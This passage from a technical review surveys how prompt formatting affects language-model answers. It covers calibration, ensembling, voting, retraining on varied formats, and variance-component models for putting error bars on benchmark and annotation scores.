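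With two answers, a negative slope reverses the order of all the questions. It turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7 but can't correct a format that has swapped only a few questions. The paper's limit on the correction doesn't allow a negative slope when there are only two answers. With more answers, different slopes can change the order within a pair, because the comparison between two answers then depends on more than their own log-odds.

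Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, fit a more general correction to the vector p of answer probabilities:

p_new = softmax(A · p + b)

The matrix A lets every answer's probability influence every other answer's score. With 14 answers, there are 210 numbers to fit, but the team reports good results with as few as five labeled examples and typically uses 10 to 100. With two answers, the formula again reduces to one cut-off, and "yes" can be on either side of it.

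### Corrections that use the hidden state

A method can get past the limit on reordered questions only if it uses information that the margin leaves out. The margin depends only on the part of the final hidden state h along w_A − w_B, the direction set by the two answer words. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that this direction often separates the classes poorly, even with a carefully chosen cut-off.

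Its method, Hidden Calibration, runs labeled questions through the model, 16 per class in the main experiments, and averages the final hidden states of each class. These averages are the class centroids. A new question gets the label of the nearest centroid. With two classes and centroids c_A and c_B, the answer is A if

(c_A − c_B) · h > (‖c_A‖² − ‖c_B‖²) / 2

This method still uses a single cut-off, but applies it along a direction learned from the labeled questions instead of one set by the answer words. Two questions that a format has put in the wrong order along w_A − w_B may be in the right order along c_A − c_B. On ten classification tests and six models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, macro-F1 was roughly 20 per cent higher than with the best competing method.

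The comparison somewhat favours Hidden Calibration because contextual and batch calibration received the same examples but ignore their labels. The centroids are also specific to the format that produced them. If a new format adds a vector d to every hidden state, the cut-off from the old centroids is wrong by (c_A − c_B) · d, which brings back the shared shift. Recalculating the centroids in the new format removes this error but requires running the labelled questions again.

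### Correcting confidence instead of answers

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, October 2026) describes CalibFormer, which aims to calibrate confidence. It leaves the model's answer unchanged and predicts how likely that answer is to be right.

CalibFormer is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 0.6 million parameters. It estimates the reliability of a language model's answer to a new question from how well the model predicts the labels of the worked examples in the prompt as it reads them one by one. At each example, CalibFormer receives the model's two highest probabilities, whether the previous answer was right, and how much probability the right answer had. The team trained it on three language models and ten tasks and then applied it to others without retraining.

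With randomly chosen worked examples, the method reduced the average expected calibration error from 25.7 to 7.2 per cent for Phi-4-mini on eight new tasks, and from 12.2 to 4.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four. A simpler method, fitting a single temperature to the worked examples, left errors of about 9 per cent for Phi-4-mini and 7 to 8 per cent for Gemini.

To turn the estimate ĉ into probabilities for all the answers, the program multiplies the logits z by a positive number T chosen so that

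max_y softmax(T · z)_y = ĉ

Multiplying the logits by a positive number never changes which is highest, so CalibFormer can't cause or repair a flip. With two answers, it keeps the original answer at a probability of at least 50 per cent, even when it estimates that this answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right and the other a 70 per cent chance. The estimate is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check. Because the worked examples share the question's format, the estimate can also reflect how well the model performs in that format overall.

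Removing a bias toward certain answers may make confidence less accurate. For GPT-J on SST-2, Abbas and colleagues found that contextual calibration raised the expected calibration error from 5.9 to 19.7 per cent, while their own correction lowered it to 4.6. On news topics, however, contextual calibration lowered the error from 28.6 to 6.9 per cent.

### Labels and access

The methods differ in what a user must supply and in how much of the model's output they need to see.

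| Method | Data needed for the estimate | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | None | Answer probabilities, 1 to 3 extra calls per prompt |
| Domain-context | Unlabeled texts | Answer probabilities, 20 extra calls per prompt |
| Prototypical | Several hundred unlabeled questions | Answer probabilities |
| Batch | About 10 unlabeled questions | Answer probabilities |
| PriDe | About 5% of the questions, unlabeled | Answer probabilities for each rotation |
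| Supervised affine | The prompt's own labeled examples | Answer probabilities, several calls per question |
| Linear probe | Usually 10 to 100 labeled examples | Answer probabilities |
| Hidden Calibration | About 16 labeled examples per class | Final hidden states |
| CalibFormer | The prompt's own labeled examples | Answer probabilities for every example |

Commercial providers rarely expose hidden states, so Hidden Calibration is mostly limited to models with public weights. If an interface returns only text, a user can estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 per question for GPT-3.5. This is expensive, and a letter that never appears in the 100 answers has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm in PriDe's formula is undefined. Dhar and colleagues found that CalibFormer still worked well for Phi-4-mini with probabilities estimated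 from only 20 samples.

Labeled examples can be used to fit the correction or added to the prompt. Abbas and colleagues compared the two uses with GPT-2-XL, starting from a prompt with four worked examples. On SST-2, adding ten more examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 66.3 to 68.9 per cent, while using them to fit the correction raised it to 86.2 per cent. The gap was smaller on a test of separating subjective from objective sentences, where accuracy was 69.3 per cent with the extra examples in the prompt and 72.9 per cent with the correction.

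## Trials that compare calibration, averaging and retraining

Most of the calibration results so far come from the teams that designed the methods, each with its own tasks, prompts and models. In 2025, Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies for format noise on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks with 1,000 questions each, and tested ten formats per task that differed in separators, spaces, casing and option numbering. The baseline used the same prompt, including its two worked examples, without correction.

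The team tested whether a method made a model more robust by measuring the spread in accuracy over the ten formats on every task, with and without the method. This gave 52 differences in spread per model. If a t-test found that their mean differed significantly from zero, the team counted the approach with the smaller average spread as the winner on that model. Otherwise, it counted a tie.

Batch calibration, which subtracts each answer's average log-probability over a batch of questions, won on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight. Template ensembles, which average the answer probabilities from several formats, won on four models but lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy the most, but it won on only one model, tied on six and lost on one. At the 5 per cent significance level, a method with no effect would produce at least one significant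 result in eight tests about a third of the time, so fine-tuning's single win is weak evidence of an effect.

Calibration should do well when measured by spread. Scattered gains and losses largely cancel in a model's accuracy, so spread mainly reflects formats that push many answers the same way, and calibration removes that shared shift. The trial doesn't show how many individual answers still flipped. In the earlier experiments on option order, dividing by a prior had a large effect on accuracy but prevented almost no flips.

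### When one answer dominates

The team then discarded questions until the most common correct answer made up 90 per cent of each task. A model that always gave that answer would be 90 per cent accurate, so they replaced accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for guessing. All methods scored lower than before, and batch calibration fell the most because it assumes that the answers are roughly balanced. The table gives each method's average rank by MCC, where 1 is best.

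| Method | Original tasks | One answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Two worked examples only | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensemble | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The ranks are more informative than the fall in MCC, because imbalance lowers the coefficient even if the model behaves exactly as before. With two answers,

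MCC = (t − u) · √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

where t and u are the shares of "yes" and "no" questions that the model answers with "yes", p is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", and q is the share of "yes" among the model's answers. A model with t = 0.8 and u = 0.2 scores 0.60 on balanced questions and 0.41 when 90 per cent of the correct answers are "yes". Compared with the uncorrected prompt on the same questions, batch calibration went from slightly better to somewhat worse.

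### How much averaging can remove

Averaging over formats also reduces the question-specific residual, which calibration leaves in place. Suppose that the residuals of N formats on a question each have variance s², and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum is N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their mean:

s² · (r + (1 − r) / N)

The table shows the standard deviation that remains, as a fraction of the original s.

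| Formats averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Assuming r = 0.3, averaging ten formats reduces the standard deviation to 0.61 of its original size, and no number of formats reduces it below 0.55. If a question has a margin of 0.5 and its residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single format gives the wrong sign 31 per cent of the time. Averaging ten formats lowers this to 21 per cent, and adding more formats cannot lower it below 18 per cent.

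Some correlation between residuals is unavoidable if the aim is to restore the answers of one reference format, because every residual includes that format's quirks. If the formats' quirks are equally large and independent of each other, r is 0.5.

Averages over different sets of formats agree with each other much better than they agree with the target. The part of the residual that all formats have in common cancels when one average is subtracted from another. For two sets of N formats with none in common, the difference between the averages has a variance of

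2s² · (1 − r) / N

Averaging over N prompt formats divides the standard deviation of the format noise by the square root of N, whatever the value of r, so ten formats reduce it to 0.32 of its original size. An ensemble can therefore look stable even when its answers are still wrong.

### Averaging probabilities or counting votes

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) introduced template ensembles, which choose the answer with the highest average probability over N templates, in *Mind Your Format*. They tested 21 models on four classification tests, using templates that varied in wording and layout. Accuracy usually stopped improving at four or five templates. The results below are for ensembles of five on SST-2 movie reviews, in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns add contextual calibration.

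| Model | One template | Ensemble | One template, calibrated | Ensemble, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 79 (17) | 85 (9) | 88 (9) | 93 (3) |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 (14) | 95 (1) | 88 (13) | 94 (3) |
| Falcon 7B | 77 (16) | 81 (0) | 79 (15) | 93 (2) |
| Falcon 40B | 79 (17) | 93 (1) | 87 (13) | 95 (0) |

Calibration and averaging worked well together for three of these four models. This would make sense if calibration removes each template's shared shift and averaging reduces what is left.

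Ensembles raised accuracy here but lowered it in the later trial by Seleznyov and colleagues. One reason may be that the later trial had less to gain, since the standard deviation across formats with probability ranking was only 1.5 to 4.5 points. Seleznyov and colleagues also found that a single bad format sometimes spoiled an ensemble's average. Their use of median accuracy over formats makes this effect more visible. If one format in ten is bad, it hardly changes the median, but a random set of five includes it half the time.

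Suppose four formats give "yes" a probability of 0.60 and a fifth gives it 0.05. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.49, so the ensemble answers "no", even though "yes" is the more likely answer under four of the five formats. A majority vote gives "yes" by four to one, because each format counts once however extreme its probabilities are. Averaging log-odds would make the problem worse, because there is no limit to how far one format could pull the total. Here the first four formats contribute about 0.4 each and the fifth contributes −2.9.

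Voting has the opposite weakness, since it counts a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Voronov and colleagues found it performed poorly on tasks with many classes, where votes can split among several answers.

Voting needs only the written answers, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. Seleznyov and colleagues tested voting on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, using ten of the 52 tasks to save money.

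| Model | Mean spread, one format | Mean spread, majority vote | Accuracy, one format | Accuracy, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.624 | 0.625 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.741 | 0.742 |

Voting reduced the spread in scores in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44 per cent in nine of them. Accuracy hardly changed. Both models date from spring 2025, and ten tasks are too few to say how much voting would help the models of late 2026.

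### Penalising answers that change easily

Sensitivity-aware decoding, the lowest-ranked method in the trial, avoids answers whose scores change easily when the input changes. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, proposed choosing the answer y with the highest value of

α · P(y | x) − (1 − α) · s(y)

where s(y) is the variance of the answer's score over several altered copies of the input, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters only if s differs between answers. If it were the same for all of them, the ranking would not change.

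The method's original results were already mixed. Although the paper's main comparison reports the highest accuracy the method reached, the method beat greedy decoding in only 25 of 75 combinations of model, task and prompt, and did worse in 44. The largest gain was for Llama 2 13B on RTE, an entailment task with two answers, where accuracy rose from 37.6 to 53.1 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

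Seleznyov and colleagues made five altered copies of each input by replacing 15 per cent of its tokens with random ones, and set α to 0.7. Random replacements can remove the words that determine the answer, so this version measures something other than format noise. If a review contains "not good" and "not" is replaced, the model's answer should change. The penalty may then count against an answer because the model based it on the right evidence.

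### Sampling paraphrases to judge confidence

Disagreement between versions of a prompt can also indicate which answers to distrust. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this disagreement to improve confidence calibration. They generated several paraphrases of a question, sampled answers to each paraphrase and measured how much the answers varied in meaning.

To measure this variation, they represented each answer as a list of numbers and added up the variances of those numbers. The total splits into two parts:

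U_total = U_between + U_within

U_between is the variance between the average answers to different paraphrases, and U_within is the average variance among answers to the same paraphrase.

The team tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two tests of factual knowledge, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They calculated how often a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one, where 50 per cent is chance. This is the AUC again, which the paper calls AUROC. It doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. Both columns use 12 samples per question.

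| Model | Test | 12 samples of one wording | 2 samples of each of 6 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 Base | TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 Base | Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Paraphrasing improved the ranking for the two chat models and made almost no difference for the base model. For GPT-3.5, one sample from each of six paraphrases gave 84.9 and 69.6 per cent on the two tests, slightly better than 12 samples of a single wording. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, also improved the AUROC but, unlike paraphrasing, lowered accuracy.

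The team also calculated the share of the total variance that lies between paraphrases. Some of it is due to chance, because averages of a few samples differ even if the wording has no effect. With two paraphrases and six samples each, they estimated this baseline at about 17 per cent. On TriviaQA, the share was 38 per cent for Llama 2 Chat and 34 per cent for the base version, so both were sensitive to wording, and the chat version was more sensitive. With six paraphrases and two samples each, the shares were only 3 to 4 points above the baseline, so the measure depends heavily on how the samples are divided among paraphrases.

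These are old models, and the method changes words as well as format. A similar procedure could vary separators or casing, but Cox and colleagues did not test this. Adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system message, which are closer to a change of format, improved the AUROC less than paraphrasing did.

### Training on many formats

Retraining is meant to make the model itself less sensitive to prompt format. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained on up to 1,000 labeled questions per task, separate from the test questions, and presented each one in several formats.

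The results hardly changed when the test formats combined familiar separators and casing in new ways, though the training had not made the models much more robust. When the team trained on about 50,000 short-answer examples from a different collection, accuracy fell below that of models given two worked examples and no extra training. The large gain in accuracy therefore came mostly from training on the tasks used in the test.

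They also tried a consistency loss, which penalises a model for giving different output probabilities to two versions of the same question:

loss = CE₁ + CE₂ + β · JS(p₁, p₂)

CE₁ and CE₂ are the usual penalties for giving the correct answer a low probability in each version, and β sets the weight of the consistency term. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the distributions p₁ and p₂ are identical. A model can satisfy this term by being consistently wrong, so the CE terms are needed to keep it accurate. The consistency loss led to a larger spread and lower accuracy than ordinary training on varied formats.

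Sadrieh and Štefánik (September 2026) compared training strategies more broadly in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, which had their own templates and contained kinds of task the models had not seen in training. These human-written templates differ in wording, framing and the order of the options, which are much larger changes than a new separator.

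The baseline used one template per dataset. Three other strategies used several templates and differed only in how they grouped examples into batches, the sets of examples used for each model update. One shuffled everything, one used a single template per batch, and one put all versions of an example into the same batch. The team also tested a consistency loss (PPCL) and a contrastive loss (CoIN), which pulls together the hidden states of the same example and pushes apart those of different examples.

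The table compares the baseline with the one-template-per-batch strategy. The scores are Rouge-L multiplied by 100. Rouge-L measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Model | Average, baseline | Average, varied | Worst template, baseline | Worst template, varied | Best-to-worst gap, baseline | Best-to-worst gap, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 31.0 | 19.9 |
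| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.9 | 53.4 | 21.0 | 36.3 | 41.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 65.3 | 41.6 | 46.2 | 33.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 64.5 | 51.9 | 49.3 | 21.1 | 23.0 |

The small models improved by 14 to 15 points on their worst template. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-8B, and Llama 3.1 8B got worse. Training the small models on one template for five times as long helped much less, so the variety of templates matters, not just the amount of training. Across all strategies, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 per cent of the average score. The two extra losses rarely did better than mixing templates alone.

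Much of the improvement may come from how the models wrote their answers. Under probability ranking, the gap between the best and worst templates hardly changed, going from 14.2 to 15.5 points for Llama 3.2 1B and from 10.3 to 9.2 for Qwen3-0.6B. If training had made the models' choices much more consistent, this gap should have narrowed too.

The benefits also shrank on new templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's probabilities for the first token of its reply under different templates. On new questions with familiar templates, training with one template per batch lowered this divergence by 58 to 78 per cent compared with the baseline. On unseen tasks with new templates, the same training lowered it by only 20 to 25 per cent in three models and raised it by 14 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. Because the tasks and templates both changed, it's unclear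 from this test which of the two caused the loss.

PPCL had the lowest divergence of all methods on familiar templates for the two Llama models, but on the unseen tasks it was the worst method for Llama 3.2 1B. CoIN separated the hidden states very well at the last token of the correct answer, where the developers applied the loss, but this advantage mostly disappeared at the last token of the prompt. A model can lower CoIN's loss by representing the answer it has just read, but doing so doesn't help before it has answered.

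### Conflicting updates

Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that different templates interfere with each other during training. When they calculated a separate gradient for each template, at least two gradients had opposite signs on 57 to 64 per cent of the parameters. Random signs would give 94 per cent for five templates. Averaging the gradients removed about a fifth of their length, as the averaging formula predicts. With a typical cosine similarity of 0.54 and five gradients of equal length, the mean has √(0.54 + 0.46 / 5), or 0.79, of the original length.

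This loss may not be harmful, because the part that cancels is specific to individual templates, and training for robustness should arguably ignore it. Putting all versions of an example in the same batch causes the most interference, yet it gave both small models their best scores on their worst templates.

In a related thesis, Sadrieh tested a remedy called Prompt-TIES. It sets the smallest 20 per cent of values in each template's gradient to zero. Then, for each parameter, it finds whether the positive or negative gradients have the larger total magnitude and averages only those. Compared with the other methods, it roughly halved the variance of a question's score across templates for the two small models. It did little to improve the worst template's average score, and it gave no advantage for the 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA.

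This is one of the few results that directly concern the question-specific residual. Sadrieh examined six questions on which a model trained on shuffled templates had been especially inconsistent. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but at least one of those answers was wrong.

The two studies differ on how best to form batches. The paper favours one template per batch, whereas shuffling gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models in the thesis. The differences are probably too small to matter much. Adding templates helped more reliably, with diminishing returns.

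### What the methods cost

Worked examples in the prompt are an easy alternative to all of these methods. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared two examples per class with calibration on seven datasets, using ten prompts of each kind. The examples gave similar or slightly larger improvements and required no access to probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, calibration was 1.5 points better on SST-2 but 8 points worse on news topics. Combining the two added little.

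Batch calibration did improve on a prompt with worked examples in Seleznyov and colleagues' trial. But that trial used two examples in total rather than two per class, and a different kind of calibration. Pecher and colleagues' prompts also varied in wording, and some didn't list the answers the model could give. Examples supply that information, so part of their benefit may come from making the task clear.

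| Method | Extra model calls per question | Labels | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | None, but a longer prompt | A few | Text only |
| Batch calibration | None | None | Answer probabilities |
| Template ensemble of 5 | 4 | None | Answer probabilities |
| Majority vote over 5 formats | 4 | None | Text only |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | About 5 | None | Answer probabilities |
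| Paraphrase sampling | 5 to 11, plus writing the paraphrases | None | Text only |
| Training on varied formats | None | Thousands | Model weights or a fine-tuning service |

Retraining takes a lot of compute once but adds none per question, whereas an ensemble of five multiplies the compute for every question by five. One training run on several templates took Sadrieh six to ten hours, on one high-end graphics processor for the small models and four for the large ones. Prompt-TIES also needs memory for a separate gradient for each template. For a model that answers millions of questions of a known kind, retraining may take less compute than asking each question five times. For a single question on a commercial model, voting over several formats is usually the only one of these corrections available, because calibration needs probabilities and a batch of similar questions.

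## Statistical models of noise in scores and annotations

Many users of language models need an average over many answers. A benchmark reports the share of questions a model gets right, and a political scientist may want the share of 10,000 news articles that criticise a government. If a prompt format unpredictably pushes some answers up and others down, the errors partly cancel in the average, and the spread between formats shows how large the remaining error is likely to be. How much the errors cancel depends on where the noise comes from.

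### Dividing up the variance

Suppose a model answers three questions in three formats, many times each. This invented table gives the percentage of runs with the right answer.

| | Format A | Format B | Format C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 95 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Question 2 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Question 3 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Mean | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60 |

Question 1 is 30 points above the overall mean of 60, and question 3 is 30 points below it. The main effect is +5 points for format A and −5 for format C. If these effects only added up, the model would get question 2 right 60 per cent of the time in format B. It actually gets it right 70 per cent of the time, and the extra 10 points are the interaction between that question and that format. Each run is either right or wrong, so answers also vary within a cell, with a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a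 right answer.

A variance component is the average square of one kind of effect. With a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the components are:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty | 0.0600 | 25.0% |
| Format's main effect | 0.0017 | 0.7% |
| Question-by-format interaction | 0.0028 | 1.2% |
| Run-to-run randomness | 0.1756 | 73.1% |

If the cells held margins measured in a fixed direction, the main effect would correspond to the shared shift b_f, and the interaction to the question-specific residual plus any stretching of the margins by a_f. The match is looser for right-or-wrong scores. A shared pull toward "yes" helps on some questions and hurts on others, so it can appear entirely as interaction, even though calibration could remove it.

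The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* points out that estimating the interaction takes several runs per cell. Each run must also generate a new reply. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that, in benchmarks scored by judge models, 99.8 per cent of the repeated calls initially returned a stored copy of an earlier reply, which made the run-to-run noise look like zero.

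### From components to an error bar

With N questions, V formats and R runs of each question in each format, the variance of the average score is

σ_q² / N + σ_f² / V + σ_qf² / (N · V) + σ_r² / (N · V · R)

where the four variances are those of questions, formats, their interaction and repeated runs. The formula comes from generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. Classical test theory puts all measurement error into one term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, while generalizability theory estimates a separate variance for each source. A researcher can then calculate the error of designs that nobody has run yet, which the theory calls a decision study.

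In the example, the interaction has a standard deviation of 5.3 points on a single question but adds only 0.17 points of error to an average over 1,000 questions. The main effect of format has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and adding questions does not reduce it because they all share the format. This effect accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance of a single answer but most of the error in a score from one format.

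For the next table, we assume that the example's components hold for a large population of questions and formats, and that the aim is to estimate the average accuracy over both.

| Design | Model calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one format, one run | 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 questions, one format, ten runs | 10,000 | 4.2 |
| 100 questions, each in ten formats | 1,000 | 3.1 |
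| 1,000 questions, divided among ten formats | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 questions, each in ten formats | 10,000 | 1.6 |

Dividing the questions among ten formats more than halves the error without extra calls, whereas running everything ten times takes ten times as many calls and barely reduces the error.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a similar demonstration with simulated ratings of language learners' writing, from three models with four prompts each. A single combination of model and prompt gave almost perfectly consistent ratings over five runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93, but its reliability was only 0.74 when differences between prompts and models counted as error. Averaging five runs raised this to 0.78, while averaging four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate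 the method and are not evidence of how real models behave.

### Brittlebench

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) divided the variance in real benchmark results into components. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and six open models on six multiple-choice tests, using 15 kinds of prompt change. These included typing errors, deleted or split words, extra spaces, personas, emotional appeals and paraphrases, so most went well beyond format.

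For each question, let p be the share of prompt versions on which the model is right. The variance of p across questions is the question component, and the average of p(1 − p) is the prompt component. The prompt component made up about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

These shares are upper limits on the effect of the prompt, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each question once per version, so the prompt component combines the main effect of each change, its interaction with the question and random variation between runs. In the invented example, dividing the variance the same way would attribute 75 per cent of it to prompts, although formats cause less than 2 per cent. The problem is smaller in Brittlebench if the models answer almost deterministically, which the team assumes but did not measure.

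Guessing also raises the prompt component. A model that makes a new random guess among four options each time has p = 0.25 on every question, so all of its variance counts as prompt sensitivity. On MMLU and GPQA, the prompt component exceeded half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have become similarly competent on these tests and now differ mainly in robustness. For GPQA and the smaller models, guessing on hard questions seems at least as likely an explanation.

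The changes closest to formatting add five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt. The accuracies are averages over the six tests, in per cent, for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Original | Quotation marks | Spaces | Line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
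| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 21.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 |

The accuracy of the two commercial models changed by less than 2 points, while quotation marks halved that of Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama's accuracy from 33.1 to 10.7 per cent, far below what guessing would give. The scoring program accepted only answers inside a special tag, so it probably could not extract answers from many of Llama's replies. Such failures also count toward the prompt component.

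In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues recommend testing models on altered prompts as well as the originals, because a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. They give no rule for allocating a fixed budget.

### Hidden measurement error

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran each combination several times and modelled the question-by-prompt interaction separately from the remaining noise. A language model produced the five prompts by rewording an instruction, so the study covers wording, not layout. Messing treats the estimated prompt effects as lower limits because one model's rewordings may be more alike than those written by different researchers.

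In the largest test, three judge models decided whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. Each judged every reply eight times with each combination of five prompts and three sampling temperatures, making 50,760 calls in total. Disagreement between judges about particular replies made up 43.9 per cent of the variance, and prompt wording about 4 per cent. The headline figures don't show how much of the prompt's share was interaction. They also can't be compared with Brittlebench's, because the two studies divide up different totals.

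Messing then calculated the error of 360 possible designs. Compared with a design using one prompt, one judge and one run, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts and eight runs cut it by only another 3 per cent, at 120 times the original cost. With a fixed budget, using fewer replies and more judges lowered the error by 9 per cent.

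MMLU has an answer key and needs no judge, so the advice there was different. The best plan was to add questions first, then prompts, with hardly any repeated runs. This plan halved the error of the usual single-prompt test at the same cost, even though questions accounted for 43.4 per cent of the variance and prompt diversity for only 0.5 per cent. The gain came after the test had used all 200 available questions. At that point the choice of questions presumably adds no further error, so a small prompt effect can be much of what remains. The halving therefore probably applies to accuracy on those 200 questions, not on all the questions MMLU might have contained.

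Ordinary error bars leave out these sources of noise. In the safety test, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the target value 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for Messing's intervals. For ratings of political ideology on a five-point scale, the nominal intervals contained it 49 per cent of the time and Messing's 93 per cent.

Unmeasured noise also lets developers benefit from selective reporting. If a developer tries K configurations and publishes only the best score, the expected gain is the expected maximum of K random draws from the noise. For ten normally distributed draws, that is about 1.5 standard deviations, or 6 points with the format effect in the invented example. In Messing's simulation of the ideology ratings, averaging over five prompts and three judges reduced this advantage by 46 per cent. Reporting ranges, as FormatSpread does, would reveal the advantage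 but not reduce it.

Messing suggests a small pilot of 30 items, two prompts and three runs (180 calls) to find the largest source of error, and at least three prompts and five runs for usable estimates of the error components.

### Prediction noise and data noise

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a simpler division. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise, because another equally good set of questions might still have been easier or harder.

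Comparing two models on the same questions reduces data noise, because models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard. If A and B are the models' scores on a question,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is large when they succeed and fail together. Wang works this out for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for two models that solve about half of them. The figures are in percentage points.

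| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging work best together because each reduces a different part of the noise. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each model's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in paired comparisons across many benchmarks, so averaging often helps.

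Wang lists prompt formatting among the sources of prediction noise but does not vary it. Applying the method to varied formats requires care, because dividing the prediction variance by the number of questions is correct only if the random choice affects each question independently. This is true when a model samples a new answer to every question, but not when all questions share one format. In the invented example, dividing in the shared-format case would wrongly shrink the main effect's contribution from 4.1 points to 0.13.

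Pairing removes a format's main effect only if the format helps or hurts both models equally. The experiments by Sclar and colleagues, in which two models swapped places between formats, show that this often fails. Anand derives the consequence for judges. If σ_s² is the variance between models and σ_sj² the variance from one judge favouring particular models, the reliability of a benchmark with a single judge can't exceed

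σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

This formula doesn't include the number of questions. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test, the limit was 0.60 with nine judges and 0.80 with only the six current ones. The same algebra applies if one format replaces one judge, although Anand did not estimate that case.

### Testing the assumptions

All these error bars treat the tested formats as random draws from a population, which is rarely well defined. The grammar of Sclar and colleagues defines one, but nobody knows whether users choose separators in the proportions it produces. Kishore notes that rewordings inflate the estimated error if they change the task and conceal the error if they are nearly identical, and recommends that two experts check the rewordings beforehand.

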